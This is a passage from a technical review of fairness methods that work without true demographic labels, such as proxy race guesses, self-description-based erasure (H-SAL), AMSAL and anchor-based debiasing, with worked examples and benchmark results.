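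The study collected quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. It assigned each voter the average monthly premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender, then compared average premiums by race in three ways. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than white voters.

| Group | Reported race | Guessed race, effect of mixing alone | Guessed race |
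|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race and compared the guessed groups. This removes all variation within racial groups and leaves only the first term of the identity. The gap for Black voters shrinks by about a third, because many white voters, who pay the least on average, are in the group labelled Black. The last column uses the actual premiums, and the gap for Black voters is 29% too large. The difference between the two columns, $1.71, is the contribution of errors that vary with the premium, and it is as large as the contribution of race.

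The cause is again the neighbourhood. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had above the statewide share, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The proxy therefore often labelled white residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and these residents paid those areas' premiums. After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

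This is close to a worst case, because the premiums in the study vary only with ZIP code, age and gender, and the proxy uses the racial make-up of the same ZIP codes. Real premiums also depend on a driver's record and car, so the errors would probably explain less of the gap. Earlier comparisons that Xin and colleagues review found errors in both directions: guessed race overstated disparities in some mortgage data and understated them in other loan data. An auditor therefore can't correct for the errors by assuming that guessed race always understates the gap. If a developer used the same kind of guess to erase race from a model, the erased direction would probably be skewed towards features tied to location.

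### What fairness on the guess guarantees

Some developers train the model, or adjust its scores, until the guessed groups have equal outcomes, instead of editing the representation. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) that this need not equalise outcomes for the true groups, even when every person's guessed group is their most likely one. They call the result folklore but could find no published proof of it.

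Their counterexample has two groups of equal size, A and B, and a score between 0 and 1. In group A, 80% of people score below 0.5 and 20% score above 0.75. In group B, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40% score above 0.75. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The best guess is A for anyone below 0.5 and B for anyone above it, which is right 90% of the time.

Suppose a lender adds 0.3 to every score below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every other score. Both guessed groups now have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so any cut-off approves the same share of each. But if the lender approves everyone above 0.55, it approves 60% of the real group A and 40% of the real group B. This is the same failure as in the covariance example, because the members of A with the wrong label all started with top scores. The risk is especially high when developers compute the guess from X itself,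 for instance by treating clusters in the representation as groups, because X then determines who gets the wrong label.

Generali Lince and colleagues also tested guessed groups on law school grades and on crime rates in American communities. The guesses gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than their own method, which uses each person's probability of belonging to a group. Their method still needs true labels to train the model that estimates those probabilities, but not when making predictions.

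*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. It describes a proxy's errors with a transition matrix, which lists the probability that a member of each true group gets each label. With two groups, the entries are t, f, 1 − t and 1 − f. If the errors are random within groups, the gap measured between the guessed groups is smaller than the true gap by a fixed proportion, which is the share of wrong labels in one guessed group plus the share in the other. In the North Carolina data, 26% of the voters labelled Black were not Black, and 10% of the voters not labelled Black were Black, so with random errors a true gap of 10 percentage points would show up as about 6.3.

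Anyone who knows the transition matrix can undo this shrinkage, and Zhu and colleagues show how to estimate the matrix without true labels by using three proxies. Three yes-or-no guesses can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers. These are enough to solve for the group's size and each proxy's two error rates, provided that the proxies do better than chance and err independently of one another within each group.

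Zhu and colleagues tested this correction on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using three classifiers that guessed race from names and were right 69% of the time on average. For seven models that predict reoffending, measuring the racial gap in predictions with the raw guesses gave an error of 41% to 51% of the true gap. The better of two versions of the correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%. Some error remained, probably because classifiers that all use names tend to be wrong about the same people. On photographs of celebrities, the researchers added random noise until the proxy for gender was right only 58% of the time. The correction reduced the error from 78% to between 9% and 20%, but they had simulated two of the three proxies to meet the independence condition.

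They also trained a model against the guesses. It had to recognise smiles while labelling men and women as smiling at equal rates:

| Labels used in training | Remaining gender gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw guesses | 0.058 | 84.2% |
| Corrected guesses | 0.015 to 0.045 | 84.7% to 86.0% |
| True labels | 0.021 | 86.5% |

The range for corrected guesses comes from six pretrained face-recognition models that Zhu and colleagues used, one at a time, to simulate the extra proxies. All six did better than the raw guesses. But a developer without true labels couldn't tell which would leave a gap of 0.015 and which would leave 0.045.

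If the errors are random, a developer can fit LEACE, a linear eraser, without knowing any error rates, because the transition matrix affects only the length of Cov(X, W). The developer still needs the error rates to measure the remaining gap.

Some guarantees hold even when the errors are not random. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study a form of fairness that doesn't require equal outcomes. Let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, f(X) the model's predicted probability and Y what actually happened. A model is *multiaccurate* if |E[g × (f(X) − Y)]| is small for every group, so its predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. It is *multicalibrated* if the same holds, on average, at each level of predicted probability.

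Replacing g with a guess changes this quantity only through people with the wrong label, and each of them contributes at most 1, because f(X) and Y both lie between 0 and 1. The true violation is therefore at most the violation measured on the guessed group plus the proxy's error rate. A second bound, useful when the model is accurate, replaces the error rate with the square root of the product of the error rate and the model's mean squared error. The developer can use whichever bound is smaller. Finding the error rate still requires true labels for a comparable sample, but both bounds hold regardless of which people the proxy mislabels.

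Bharti and colleagues then adjusted decision trees until they were well calibrated on the guessed groups. The largest possible violation in any true group fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income in California, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for a diagnosis from chest X-rays.

These figures are less reassuring for small groups. The definition averages over the whole population, so a group's violation can never exceed its share of the population. A group that makes up 5% of the population would satisfy a limit of 0.13 even if the model were wrong about every member. Calibration is also a different goal from erasure, since a well-calibrated model may rely heavily on race.

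### Whether to guess at all

Critics object that guessing people's race without asking them is an intrusion, whatever the purpose. When applicants decline to state their race, a lender that guesses it from their surnames and a census table overrides their choice. A more accurate guess reveals more about them, so improving the proxy strengthens this objection.

Zhu and colleagues answer that developers should prefer weak proxies and add noise to strong ones. If a developer flips each label with probability 0.4, seeing a label changes the odds on the underlying guess by a factor of at most 1.5. This works well with a linear eraser because random flips at that rate multiply both terms of the covariance identity by 0.2, which leaves the direction unchanged, though the developer needs about 25 times as much data. The noise protects people against anyone who obtains the stored labels, but not against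 the lender, which still has their names and addresses and can repeat the calculation without noise.

Bharti and colleagues argue that predictive models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly, so refusing to guess a customer's race does not keep it out of the decision. This is a strong argument for some kind of check, but a weaker one for recording a guessed race in each customer's file. Fitting LEACE for a two-valued attribute takes a single vector of covariances, so a lender can compute the guesses, calculate the vector and then delete the guesses. This is much less intrusive than keeping a permanent record, although it would probably still need a legal exception in the EU.

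A trusted third party could collect self-reported race and give the lender only the vector. Xin and colleagues cite British government work on such intermediaries, which let organisations test for unfairness without seeing anyone's race. If enough people volunteered their race, guessing it would be unnecessary, but the vector would be based only on people willing to answer.

Guessed labels also work badly for people who don't fit the categories well. *IDEAL* (2023), a project on race and ethnicity data in New York, found that surname and address methods can help spot groups that health records may miss, but are not an appropriate replacement for asking people. The workers' compensation study left out its estimates for Native American and multiracial claimants because BISG is less reliable for them. In the North Carolina data, only 13% of the voters outside the four largest groups got the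 right label. An eraser fitted to those guesses would give these voters little protection, and a check that used the same guesses could not reliably detect the failure.

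## Erasing with profile text or population shares

A linear eraser requires an estimate of how a representation varies with the guarded attribute, and a developer can make one without guessing anyone's race or gender. Many websites hold short texts in which users describe themselves. Other organisations have only totals, for example from an anonymous survey in which 40% of staff said they were women. Two algorithms use these sources, and both extend SAL, which removes the directions in which the representation (X) covaries most with the attribute (Z).

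### Replacing the label with a self-description

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use the text that people write about themselves in place of a label. Their method, H-SAL, has five steps:

1. Pair each input, such as an answer on a question-and-answer site, with its author's self-description.
2. Run both texts through a language model, which turns the input into a list of numbers x and the self-description into another list h.
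3. Subtract the averages and compute the cross-covariance matrix Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ. Each entry is the covariance of one number in X with one number in H.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to Ω. This gives a set of directions in X, the left singular vectors, ranked by how strongly X covaries with the self-descriptions along each one.
5. Project out the top k directions: x̂ = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)x, where the columns of Uₖ are those directions.

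The developer needs self-descriptions only to fit the eraser, and can then apply it to answers by people who never wrote one.

With labels, SAL can remove at most as many directions as the label has components, which for gender is one or two. A self-description becomes hundreds or thousands of numbers, so k can be much larger and the developer has to choose it. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways to choose k without labels. If the singular values drop sharply, the developer can set k there. If they decline smoothly, the developer can set a limit on how much accuracy to lose on the main task and raise k until validation data shows that loss. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on a mathematics forum, the singular values declined gradually, so the first rule would have given no clear answer.

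### When H-SAL removes the right directions

When the attribute Z has two values, X covaries with it along a single direction. H-SAL meets the zero-covariance condition from *LEACE*, and so succeeds, if that direction lies in the span of the k directions H-SAL removes.

As with guessed labels, it helps to split the covariance in two. Let BH be the best linear prediction of Z from the self-description, and R the error of that prediction, which is uncorrelated with H. Then

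Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, H)Bᵀ + Cov(X, R)

The first term is a combination of the left singular vectors of Ω, so H-SAL deletes it if k is large enough. The second term comes from the part of the attribute that self-descriptions don't reflect, and H-SAL removes it only by accident. Suppose a forum's users write about their jobs in their profiles and never hint at their gender, but men and women phrase their answers differently. Then all the information about gender in X is in the second term.

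Even the first term may remain, because the method ranks directions by their covariance with the whole self-description rather than with Z. In an invented example, a representation has three features that record topic, seniority and gender. Each covaries only with the matching feature of the profile, and the covariances are 5, 4 and 0.5. The singular values drop sharply after the second, so a developer who follows the first rule sets k = 2. This deletes topic and seniority but leaves gender in place, even if the profile predicts gender perfectly.

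Shao and colleagues support their method with a bound on how correlations pass through the self-description. First rescale X, H and Z so that each has uncorrelated components with variance 1. Let ρ₁ be the strongest correlation between any direction in X and any direction in Z, ρ₂ the same for X and H, and ρ₃ the same for H and Z. Let c be the alignment between the direction in H that correlates best with X and the one that correlates best with Z, so that c is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Then, provided certain signs agree,

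ρ₁ ≥ f(ρ₂, f(ρ₃, c)), where f(a, b) = max(0, ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)))

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and f adds two angles and takes the cosine of the total, or zero if the total exceeds 90°. Suppose ρ₂ and ρ₃ are both 0.9, an angle of about 26°. If c = 1, the inner f is 0.9 and the bound is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. If c = 0.5, an angle of 60°, the three angles add up to about 112° and the bound is 0. So the bound can be zero even when a self-description correlates strongly with both the answers and the attribute, because different parts of it may account for the two correlations. With both correlations at 0.9, the bound is positive only if the alignment c exceeds about 0.78.

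The bound concerns how strongly X and Z are related before erasure. A developer can use it to establish that there is something to remove, but it doesn't limit what remains afterwards. In the favourable case, with ρ₃ = 0.9 and a two-valued attribute, the self-description accounts for 81% of the variance in Z. If X carries the other 19% in a separate direction, that direction has no covariance with H, so H-SAL can't find it. Its correlation with Z, √0.19 or about 0.44, would survive erasure for any k at which that direction isn't removed.

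### The Stack Exchange benchmark

To test the method, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites: Stack Overflow (programming), Mathematics, Super User (computing) and English. The task is to predict, from a question's title and an answer, whether the answer's score reached a threshold of two or three points. The self-description is the "About Me" text on the author's profile, which 89% to 92% of candidate users had filled in adequately.

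The benchmark compares groups defined by five attributes. Reputation groups users by how much approval they have earned, and engagement by how active they are. Country covers the five most common countries in each community, taken from the profile's location field. Display name sorts users into five clusters of similar names, which an algorithm found without reference to any demographic group. For gender, Shao and colleagues matched first names to lists of babies born in England and Wales since 1996 and dropped ambiguous matches. The gender labels are therefore guesses, and the benchmark is comparing users who have typically male names with users who have typically female names. This comparison cannot show whether the method works for people whose names suggest the wrong gender.

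Each user appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier can't score well by recognising individuals. The experiments used BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, a logistic regression predicted helpfulness from the edited representation. Group disparity combines the difference between groups in this classifier's accuracy on helpful answers with the same difference for unhelpful answers. With more than two groups, twice the standard deviation replaces the difference. The table gives this disparity in percentage points, averaged over the three models, for the largest and the smallest community.

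| Attribute | Stack Overflow, no erasure | SAL with labels | H-SAL | English, no erasure | SAL with labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Engagement | 7.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

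Across all four communities, H-SAL left a smaller disparity than SAL with labels in 13 of 20 such comparisons, a larger one in five and the same in two. Removing 50 random directions changed the disparity by at most 2 points, so the large reductions depend on which directions are removed. Shao and colleagues attribute H-SAL's advantage to the coarseness of labels, since a five-way country label leaves out the places, employers and qualifications that a profile mentions. A single H-SAL eraser can also reduce several disparities at once, whereas SAL needs a separate run for each attribute.

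This is surprisingly good for a method that never sees the attribute, but H-SAL had an advantage in the comparison because it removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only as many as the label supports. When Shao and colleagues let both remove 50, H-SAL had the smaller disparity in ten cases and SAL in eight. Even this count is unreliable, because in the four gender comparisons the 50-direction version of SAL raised accuracy by 2.4 to 9.1 points, which is odd for a step that can only remove information. With only five directions, H-SAL did worse than SAL with labels in every community for both reputation and engagement. On Stack Overflow the reputation gap was 2.1 points with five directions, 0.7 with 24 and 0.3 with 50. One would expect this if the direction that matters for reputation is spread over many of the singular vectors.

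The larger cut also comes with lower accuracy. H-SAL was less accurate than SAL with labels in all 20 comparisons, and lost between 0.7 and 3.9 points relative to no erasure. The largest loss was for country on the Mathematics site, where accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Guessing gets 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Some of the fall in disparity may therefore come from a weaker classifier, because one that guessed at random would treat every group alike. A profile that mentions a degree in linguistics may reveal something about the author's background, but it is also a legitimate sign that an answer about grammar is good. The loss of accuracy could be much larger in hiring, where a self-description consists largely of qualifications.

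Several of the differences are too small to trust. The English test set for gender has 532 answers, and the 95% interval for the disparity after H-SAL runs from 3.2 to 18.8 points, almost the same as before erasure. On Stack Overflow, the interval for reputation fell from 7.7–9.5 points to 0.1–1.3. These intervals come from resampling individual answers with the classifier held fixed. They probably understate the uncertainty, because answers by the same person resemble one another. Results also differ between models in ways the averages don't show. With Llama on the English site, H-SAL raised the disparity between countries from 6.5 to 10.9 points. The benchmark supports the claim that a self-description can do about as well as a label when there is plenty of data, but not that it does better.

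The main experiments also did not test the rules for choosing k without labels. Shao and colleagues used k = 50 because it reduced disparity most, which they could only know from the labels. They note that k = 24 often gives a better balance. On the English site, a developer choosing among the tested values and willing to lose one point of test accuracy would have stopped at k = 10, leaving a reputation gap of 6.1 points instead of 4.9.

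H-SAL's results were strongest for display names, where it had the smallest disparity in all four communities, but these results raise a different doubt. Shao and colleagues trained probes to predict each attribute from the self-descriptions. In 11 of 12 tests on display names, the probes were less accurate than always guessing the largest cluster. This could happen even with some real signal if the probes gave small clusters extra weight. For reputation, gender and engagement, where guessing gets about 50%, the probes reached 62% to 75%. If self-descriptions contain so little about display names, H-SAL may have narrowed the gap between display-name clusters by removing something else, such as signs of seniority that differ between the clusters.

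A probe on the edited answers could help settle this, but the benchmark measures disparity and accuracy, not leakage. A developer who wants to share the representations rather than the predictions would need a separate test.

H-SAL doesn't assign anyone to a group, so it avoids part of the objection to guessing people's race. However, EU law may still treat some self-descriptions as special-category data.

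### Knowing only how many people are in each group

An older algorithm, AMSAL, needs less information. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, assume that the developer has the inputs and, separately, an unordered list of attribute values. For gender, such a list contains no more information than the shares of women and men. AMSAL tries to work out which value belongs to which input.

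It starts from a random assignment and then alternates between two steps. The maximisation step takes the current assignment as correct, computes the covariance of X with the assigned values, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions U in X and V in Z along which the two covary most. The assignment step holds these directions fixed and reassigns the values so that inputs and values match as closely as possible along them. In symbols, it chooses the assignment π that maximises

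Σ ⟨Uᵀxᵢ, Vᵀz_π(i)⟩

subject to a limit on how many inputs can receive each value. In the experiments this limit was 20% to 30% above or below the known share. Shao and colleagues ran up to 100 rounds from each of three random starting points and kept the result with the highest objective. They then erased with SAL or with INLP, the iterative linear method.

AMSAL relies on the idea that a strong correlation between many inputs and a set of attribute values is unlikely to be a coincidence. Shao and colleagues show that, with enough data and under some assumptions, the true assignment very probably gives a stronger overall covariance than a random one. But the algorithm searches for the strongest covariance it can find, so the true assignment has to give a stronger covariance than every other way of dividing the inputs into groups of about the right size, not just a random one.

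The four CVs used earlier to illustrate SAL show how this can go wrong. The women's CVs are A = (3, −1) and B = (−1, 3), and the men's are C = (0, −2) and D = (−2, 0). In this example, the developer knows only that there are two women and two men. A split's score is the distance between the sum of the two CVs on one side and the sum of the two on the other. The true split, A and B against C and D, scores 5.7, while splitting A and C from B and D scores 8.5. The alternation can settle on either split, depending on where it starts, but keeping the one with the highest objective means choosing the wrong one. SAL then removes the direction that separates A and C from B and D. Both women's CVs become (1, 1) and both men's become (−1, −1), so the edited representation contains only gender.

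### Where the assignment worked

AMSAL assigned every word to the correct gender on word vectors from GloVe, a standard collection that represents each word as a list of numbers. The data was unusually easy. Shao and colleagues ranked the 150,000 most common words along the direction from "he" to "she" and kept the 7,500 at each end, discarding the 135,000 in the middle and leaving two well-separated clusters of equal size. K-means, a basic clustering method, also got every word right. Shao and colleagues conclude that this dataset, which many studies of debiasing have used, is "trivial to debias".

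Biographies are a better test. The task was to predict from a biography which of 28 professions the person has, and the gender labels came from pronouns and names. With BERT representations, AMSAL assigned the right gender to 85% of people and k-means to 100%, so gender must be the main division in those representations. With FastText, which uses simpler word vectors, both methods were right only about 55% of the time. The table compares erasure based on AMSAL's assignment with erasure based on the dataset's labels. Before erasure, the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession was 0.20 with both models, and accuracy was 79% with BERT and 77% with FastText.

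| Representation and eraser | Gap, AMSAL's assignment | Gap, dataset's labels | Accuracy, AMSAL's assignment | Accuracy, dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, INLP | 0.09 | 0.08 | 67% | 68% |
| BERT, SAL | 0.18 | 0.18 | 79% | 79% |
| FastText, INLP | 0.21 | 0.09 | 73% | 74% |
| FastText, SAL | 0.17 | 0.12 | 74% | 76% |

With BERT, erasure worked almost as well without the labels, even when the assignment was wrong for 15% of people, as one would expect if the errors were close to random. With FastText, INLP lost accuracy and did not reduce the gap. A much simpler method did better there. Shao and colleagues guessed gender by counting male and female words in each biography, and the results almost exactly matched those from the dataset's labels. Those labels come from a similar word list, so the close match is unsurprising, but it suggests trying an obvious proxy before AMSAL. Such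 a word list is harder to write for age or race.

AMSAL can also handle several attributes at once. In one test, the task was to predict sentiment on a five-point scale from more than 3,000 tweets by 817 people, and AMSAL received the combined shares of two genders and three age groups. The difference between groups in the spread of prediction errors fell from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender and from 0.031 to 0.026 for age, while the average error rose slightly, from 0.745 to 0.754. Erasure with the true genders and ages did no better, leaving differences of 0.003 for gender and 0.029 for age, so this dataset may be too small to distinguish a good assignment from a mediocre one.

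Results on whole language models were mixed. One test measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a pair, where 50% is ideal. For gender stereotypes in BERT, AMSAL reduced this rate from 57.3% to 54.2%, and SAL with true labels reduced it to 51.5%. For religion, AMSAL raised the rate from 62.9% to 64.8%, and better labels would not have helped, since SAL with true labels raised it to 67.6%.

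### Erasing the task by mistake

AMSAL failed most clearly on tweets labelled for sentiment and for the author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location. Half of the tweets were positive, and half came from each of the two racial groups. AMSAL therefore looked for a split into two equal halves, and the tweets divided more strongly by sentiment than by race. Its assignments matched the author's race 55% to 59% of the time and the tweet's sentiment 74% to 76% of the time. The eraser then removed sentiment, which the classifier was supposed to predict.

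| Assignment used | Accuracy with SAL | Racial gap with SAL | Accuracy with INLP | Racial gap with INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 77% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.14 |
| AMSAL | 52% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.14 |
| AMSAL with a labelled seed | 57% | 0.29 | 75% | 0.08 |
| Dataset's labels | 76% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.10 |

When SAL used AMSAL's assignment, it reduced accuracy nearly to chance and slightly widened the racial gap. INLP returned the data unchanged because the signal in the assignment was too weak.

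Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80% positive tweets and an even split by race, so a split by sentiment no longer has the right proportions. They report that this significantly mitigates the problem, but their results are less encouraging. They scored the classifier by macro F1, which averages performance over the two classes, because always answering "positive" would now be right 80% of the time. AMSAL reduced the racial gap from 0.06 to 0.04 but cut the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.49, close to the 0.44 for always answering "positive". With the dataset's labels, SAL kept the score at 0.65, but the gap rose to 0.09.

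The slack in the shares also limits how much unequal proportions can help. If the algorithm may go 30% above or below the known share, it can assign a value that half the people hold to between 35% and 65% of the inputs. A task label with a 60% share would still fit in that range.

Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the assignment with the task labels, which developers do have, before erasing anything. If the two agree closely, the algorithm has probably found the task, and erasure will damage performance on it. This check is easy and would have caught the failure on tweets, but it can't confirm that the algorithm has found the attribute. An assignment that followed text length or the author's age would also pass the check, and the developer would then erase the wrong information without an obvious drop in accuracy.

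The other remedy is a small labelled sample, or seed, which was 20% of the examples in most of the experiments. Shao and colleagues used the seed only to choose among the candidate assignments that the algorithm had already produced, picking the one that was most accurate on the seed instead of the one with the highest objective. With BERT biographies, this raised the accuracy of the assignment from 85% to 99%. In the four-CV example, one labelled woman and one labelled man could be enough to reject the wrong split.

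If every candidate follows sentiment, though, even the best one is poor. On the balanced tweets, the seed raised SAL's accuracy only from 52% to 57%, and the racial gap was double the gap without erasure. The seed worked much better with INLP, where the gap fell to 0.08 and accuracy dropped by two points. The method gives developers no way to predict which of these outcomes they will get.

A seed of that size may also make AMSAL unnecessary. A fifth of the 30,000 tweets is 6,000 labelled examples, and Shao and colleagues found in their original work on SAL that it needs relatively few labels. A developer could fit SAL directly to the labelled tweets and ignore the rest. That eraser would at least target race, and in the balanced experiment SAL with the full set of labels kept accuracy at 76%.

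## Steering by a few reference examples

H-SAL and AMSAL both need some data about the people in the training set, even if only a profile or a head count, while methods that use anchors need less. An *anchor* is a reference example or a fixed direction that marks where a concept lies in the representation. A developer might write the sentence "This is a biography about a female", run it through the model, and treat the result as the location of "female" in the representation. Individual records need no labels, because the method uses each record's position relative to the anchors.

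### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

The idea goes back to word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and occupations lined up along it by stereotype, with "nurse" and "receptionist" towards "she" and "captain" and "architect" towards "he". A single pair is a noisy guide, since "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb. They therefore took ten pairs, including woman–man and daughter–son, and used the one direction g that explained most of the variation in the ten differences. Then they removed it from every word that ought to be neutral:

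w′ = w − (w · g)g

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" rescaled each edited word vector to length 1, then adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

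Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information was left after the edit. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned furthest towards each gender and used k-means to sort the edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this kind of indirect bias, but had no ground truth to measure it against.

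Linear guardedness requires equal group averages, and the he–she direction only approximates the difference between the average female-leaning word and the average male-leaning word. Whatever part of that difference is perpendicular to g survives. Since k-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, a linear probe could probably have found much of what remained. (The test used the most strongly gendered words, so ordinary words would be harder to sort.)

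### Prototype sentences

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024), in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, use whole sentences as anchors while fine-tuning a language model. Their method, DAFair, starts from ten pairs of texts that ChatGPT wrote for each task, such as "A man who excelled in his field" and the same sentence about a woman. Training samples four pairs at a time. Let x be the representation of a training text, and aⱼ and bⱼ the representations of the two anchors in pair j. DAFair turns the text's similarities to the two anchors into shares that add up to one, then penalises unequal shares:

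pⱼ = exp(x · aⱼ) / (exp(x · aⱼ) + exp(x · bⱼ))

Loss = task loss + λ Σⱼ KL((pⱼ, 1 − pⱼ) ‖ (½, ½))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they become more unequal. If the similarities are 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27%, and the penalty is 0.11.

The share pⱼ depends only on the difference between the similarities, x · (aⱼ − bⱼ), so the penalty is zero exactly when x is perpendicular to aⱼ − bⱼ. This makes DAFair a version of the he–she method that uses sentences instead of words. The main difference is that DAFair teaches the model to avoid the direction during fine-tuning, instead of removing it afterwards.

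Because the model keeps changing, DAFair re-encodes the anchors every 200 batches. This means the penalty also falls if the model comes to represent the two anchor sentences almost identically, even if its representations of real biographies of women and men remain as different as before. A newly trained probe for gender would reveal this, but Iskander and colleagues measured gaps in outcomes and did not test for leakage.

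They tested DAFair on predicting professions from biographies and sentiment from tweets, with BERT and with DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. To set λ without demographic labels, they chose the strongest setting that kept at least 97% of the original accuracy. The table compares DAFair with JTT and BLIND, two methods that reweight training examples without using group information. Each cell shows the gap between groups in how often the model predicts the correct answer, in percentage points, with overall accuracy in brackets. The groups are women and men for biographies, and Black and white authors for tweets.

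| Method | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, DeBERTa | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 14.7 (83.4%) | 14.6 (83.4%) | 25.3 (79.2%) | 29.6 (78.4%) |
| JTT | 14.2 (81.3%) | 14.3 (82.0%) | 23.7 (78.1%) | 28.1 (77.4%) |
| BLIND | 13.8 (82.5%) | 13.9 (82.4%) | 22.7 (76.5%) | 27.3 (77.2%) |
| DAFair | 12.3 (82.3%) | 12.9 (82.2%) | 21.7 (77.2%) | 26.2 (77.9%) |

DAFair has the smallest gap in every column, but it closes only 11% to 16% of the original gap. Its lead over BLIND on tweets is about one point, while BLIND's results varied by more than two points between runs. With BERT on tweets, BLIND did better than DAFair on the paper's three other fairness measures.

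DAFair left a smaller gap than INLP and two similar methods that rely on labels when those methods had up to 1,000 labelled biographies or 100 labelled tweets. With 100,000 biographies or 1,000 tweets, the labelled methods did better. A variant called Semi-DAFair replaces the written sentences with the average representation of a few labelled examples from each group. It improved on DAFair, and adding more labels did not help further.

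Anchors had no effect on fairness in a newer experiment. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned LegalBERT to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a case. One version of the training used 19 gendered word pairs. Another used 38 pairs such as sincere–dishonest and capable–incapable, based on a psychological theory that stereotypes vary along warmth and competence. Over five runs, neither version reduced the average gap in predictions between groups, which stayed at about 0.15 for gender and 0.12 for ethnicity. Pairing the warmth and competence words at random did not change the gaps either.

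This doesn't refute DAFair, because the loss tested here pushes the two words of a pair apart, while DAFair's makes documents equally similar to both. The gender result is also weaker than it looks, because it compares 931 judgments containing any gendered word, male or female, with 69 containing none, so it cannot detect a gap between women and men. Still, the shuffled pairs are a useful control that DAFair's evaluation lacks. Without a run on irrelevant sentence pairs, we can't tell how much of DAFair's modest improvement comes from the anchors' meaning and how much from adding a penalty of any kind.

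### Choosing the place before training

With the he–she direction and with DAFair, the developer has to find out where the model has put a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, decide where it will go before training begins. They tested the idea on an autoencoder that compresses a colour into four numbers, scales these to length 1, and reconstructs the colour from them. The concept is "red", and its assigned place is the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). In its simplest form, the loss is

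Loss = ‖x − y‖² + λ₁ × average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂ × ℓ × (1 − z · v)

where x is the colour, y its reconstruction and z its compressed form, and ℓ is 1 for examples labelled red and 0 for the rest. The middle term averages over pairs of colours and spreads them out. Its high exponent means that it acts only on near-duplicates: a pair with similarity 0.99 contributes 0.37, and a pair with similarity 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The last term pulls labelled reds towards the chosen axis. Unlabelled reds follow them, since the autoencoder tends to put similar colours close together.

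The labels were rare and noisy. Pure red received its label only 8% of the time, and less red colours received it less often. This gave about 83 labels in 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%.

Once the model is trained, the developer can reversibly suppress red by subtracting the component of z along v for colours on red's side of the axis. The developer can also delete red permanently by setting every weight into or out of that axis to zero. The table shows the reconstruction error after each intervention, compared with 0.00 for every colour beforehand.

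| Colour | Suppression | Deletion | Deletion with the axis reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

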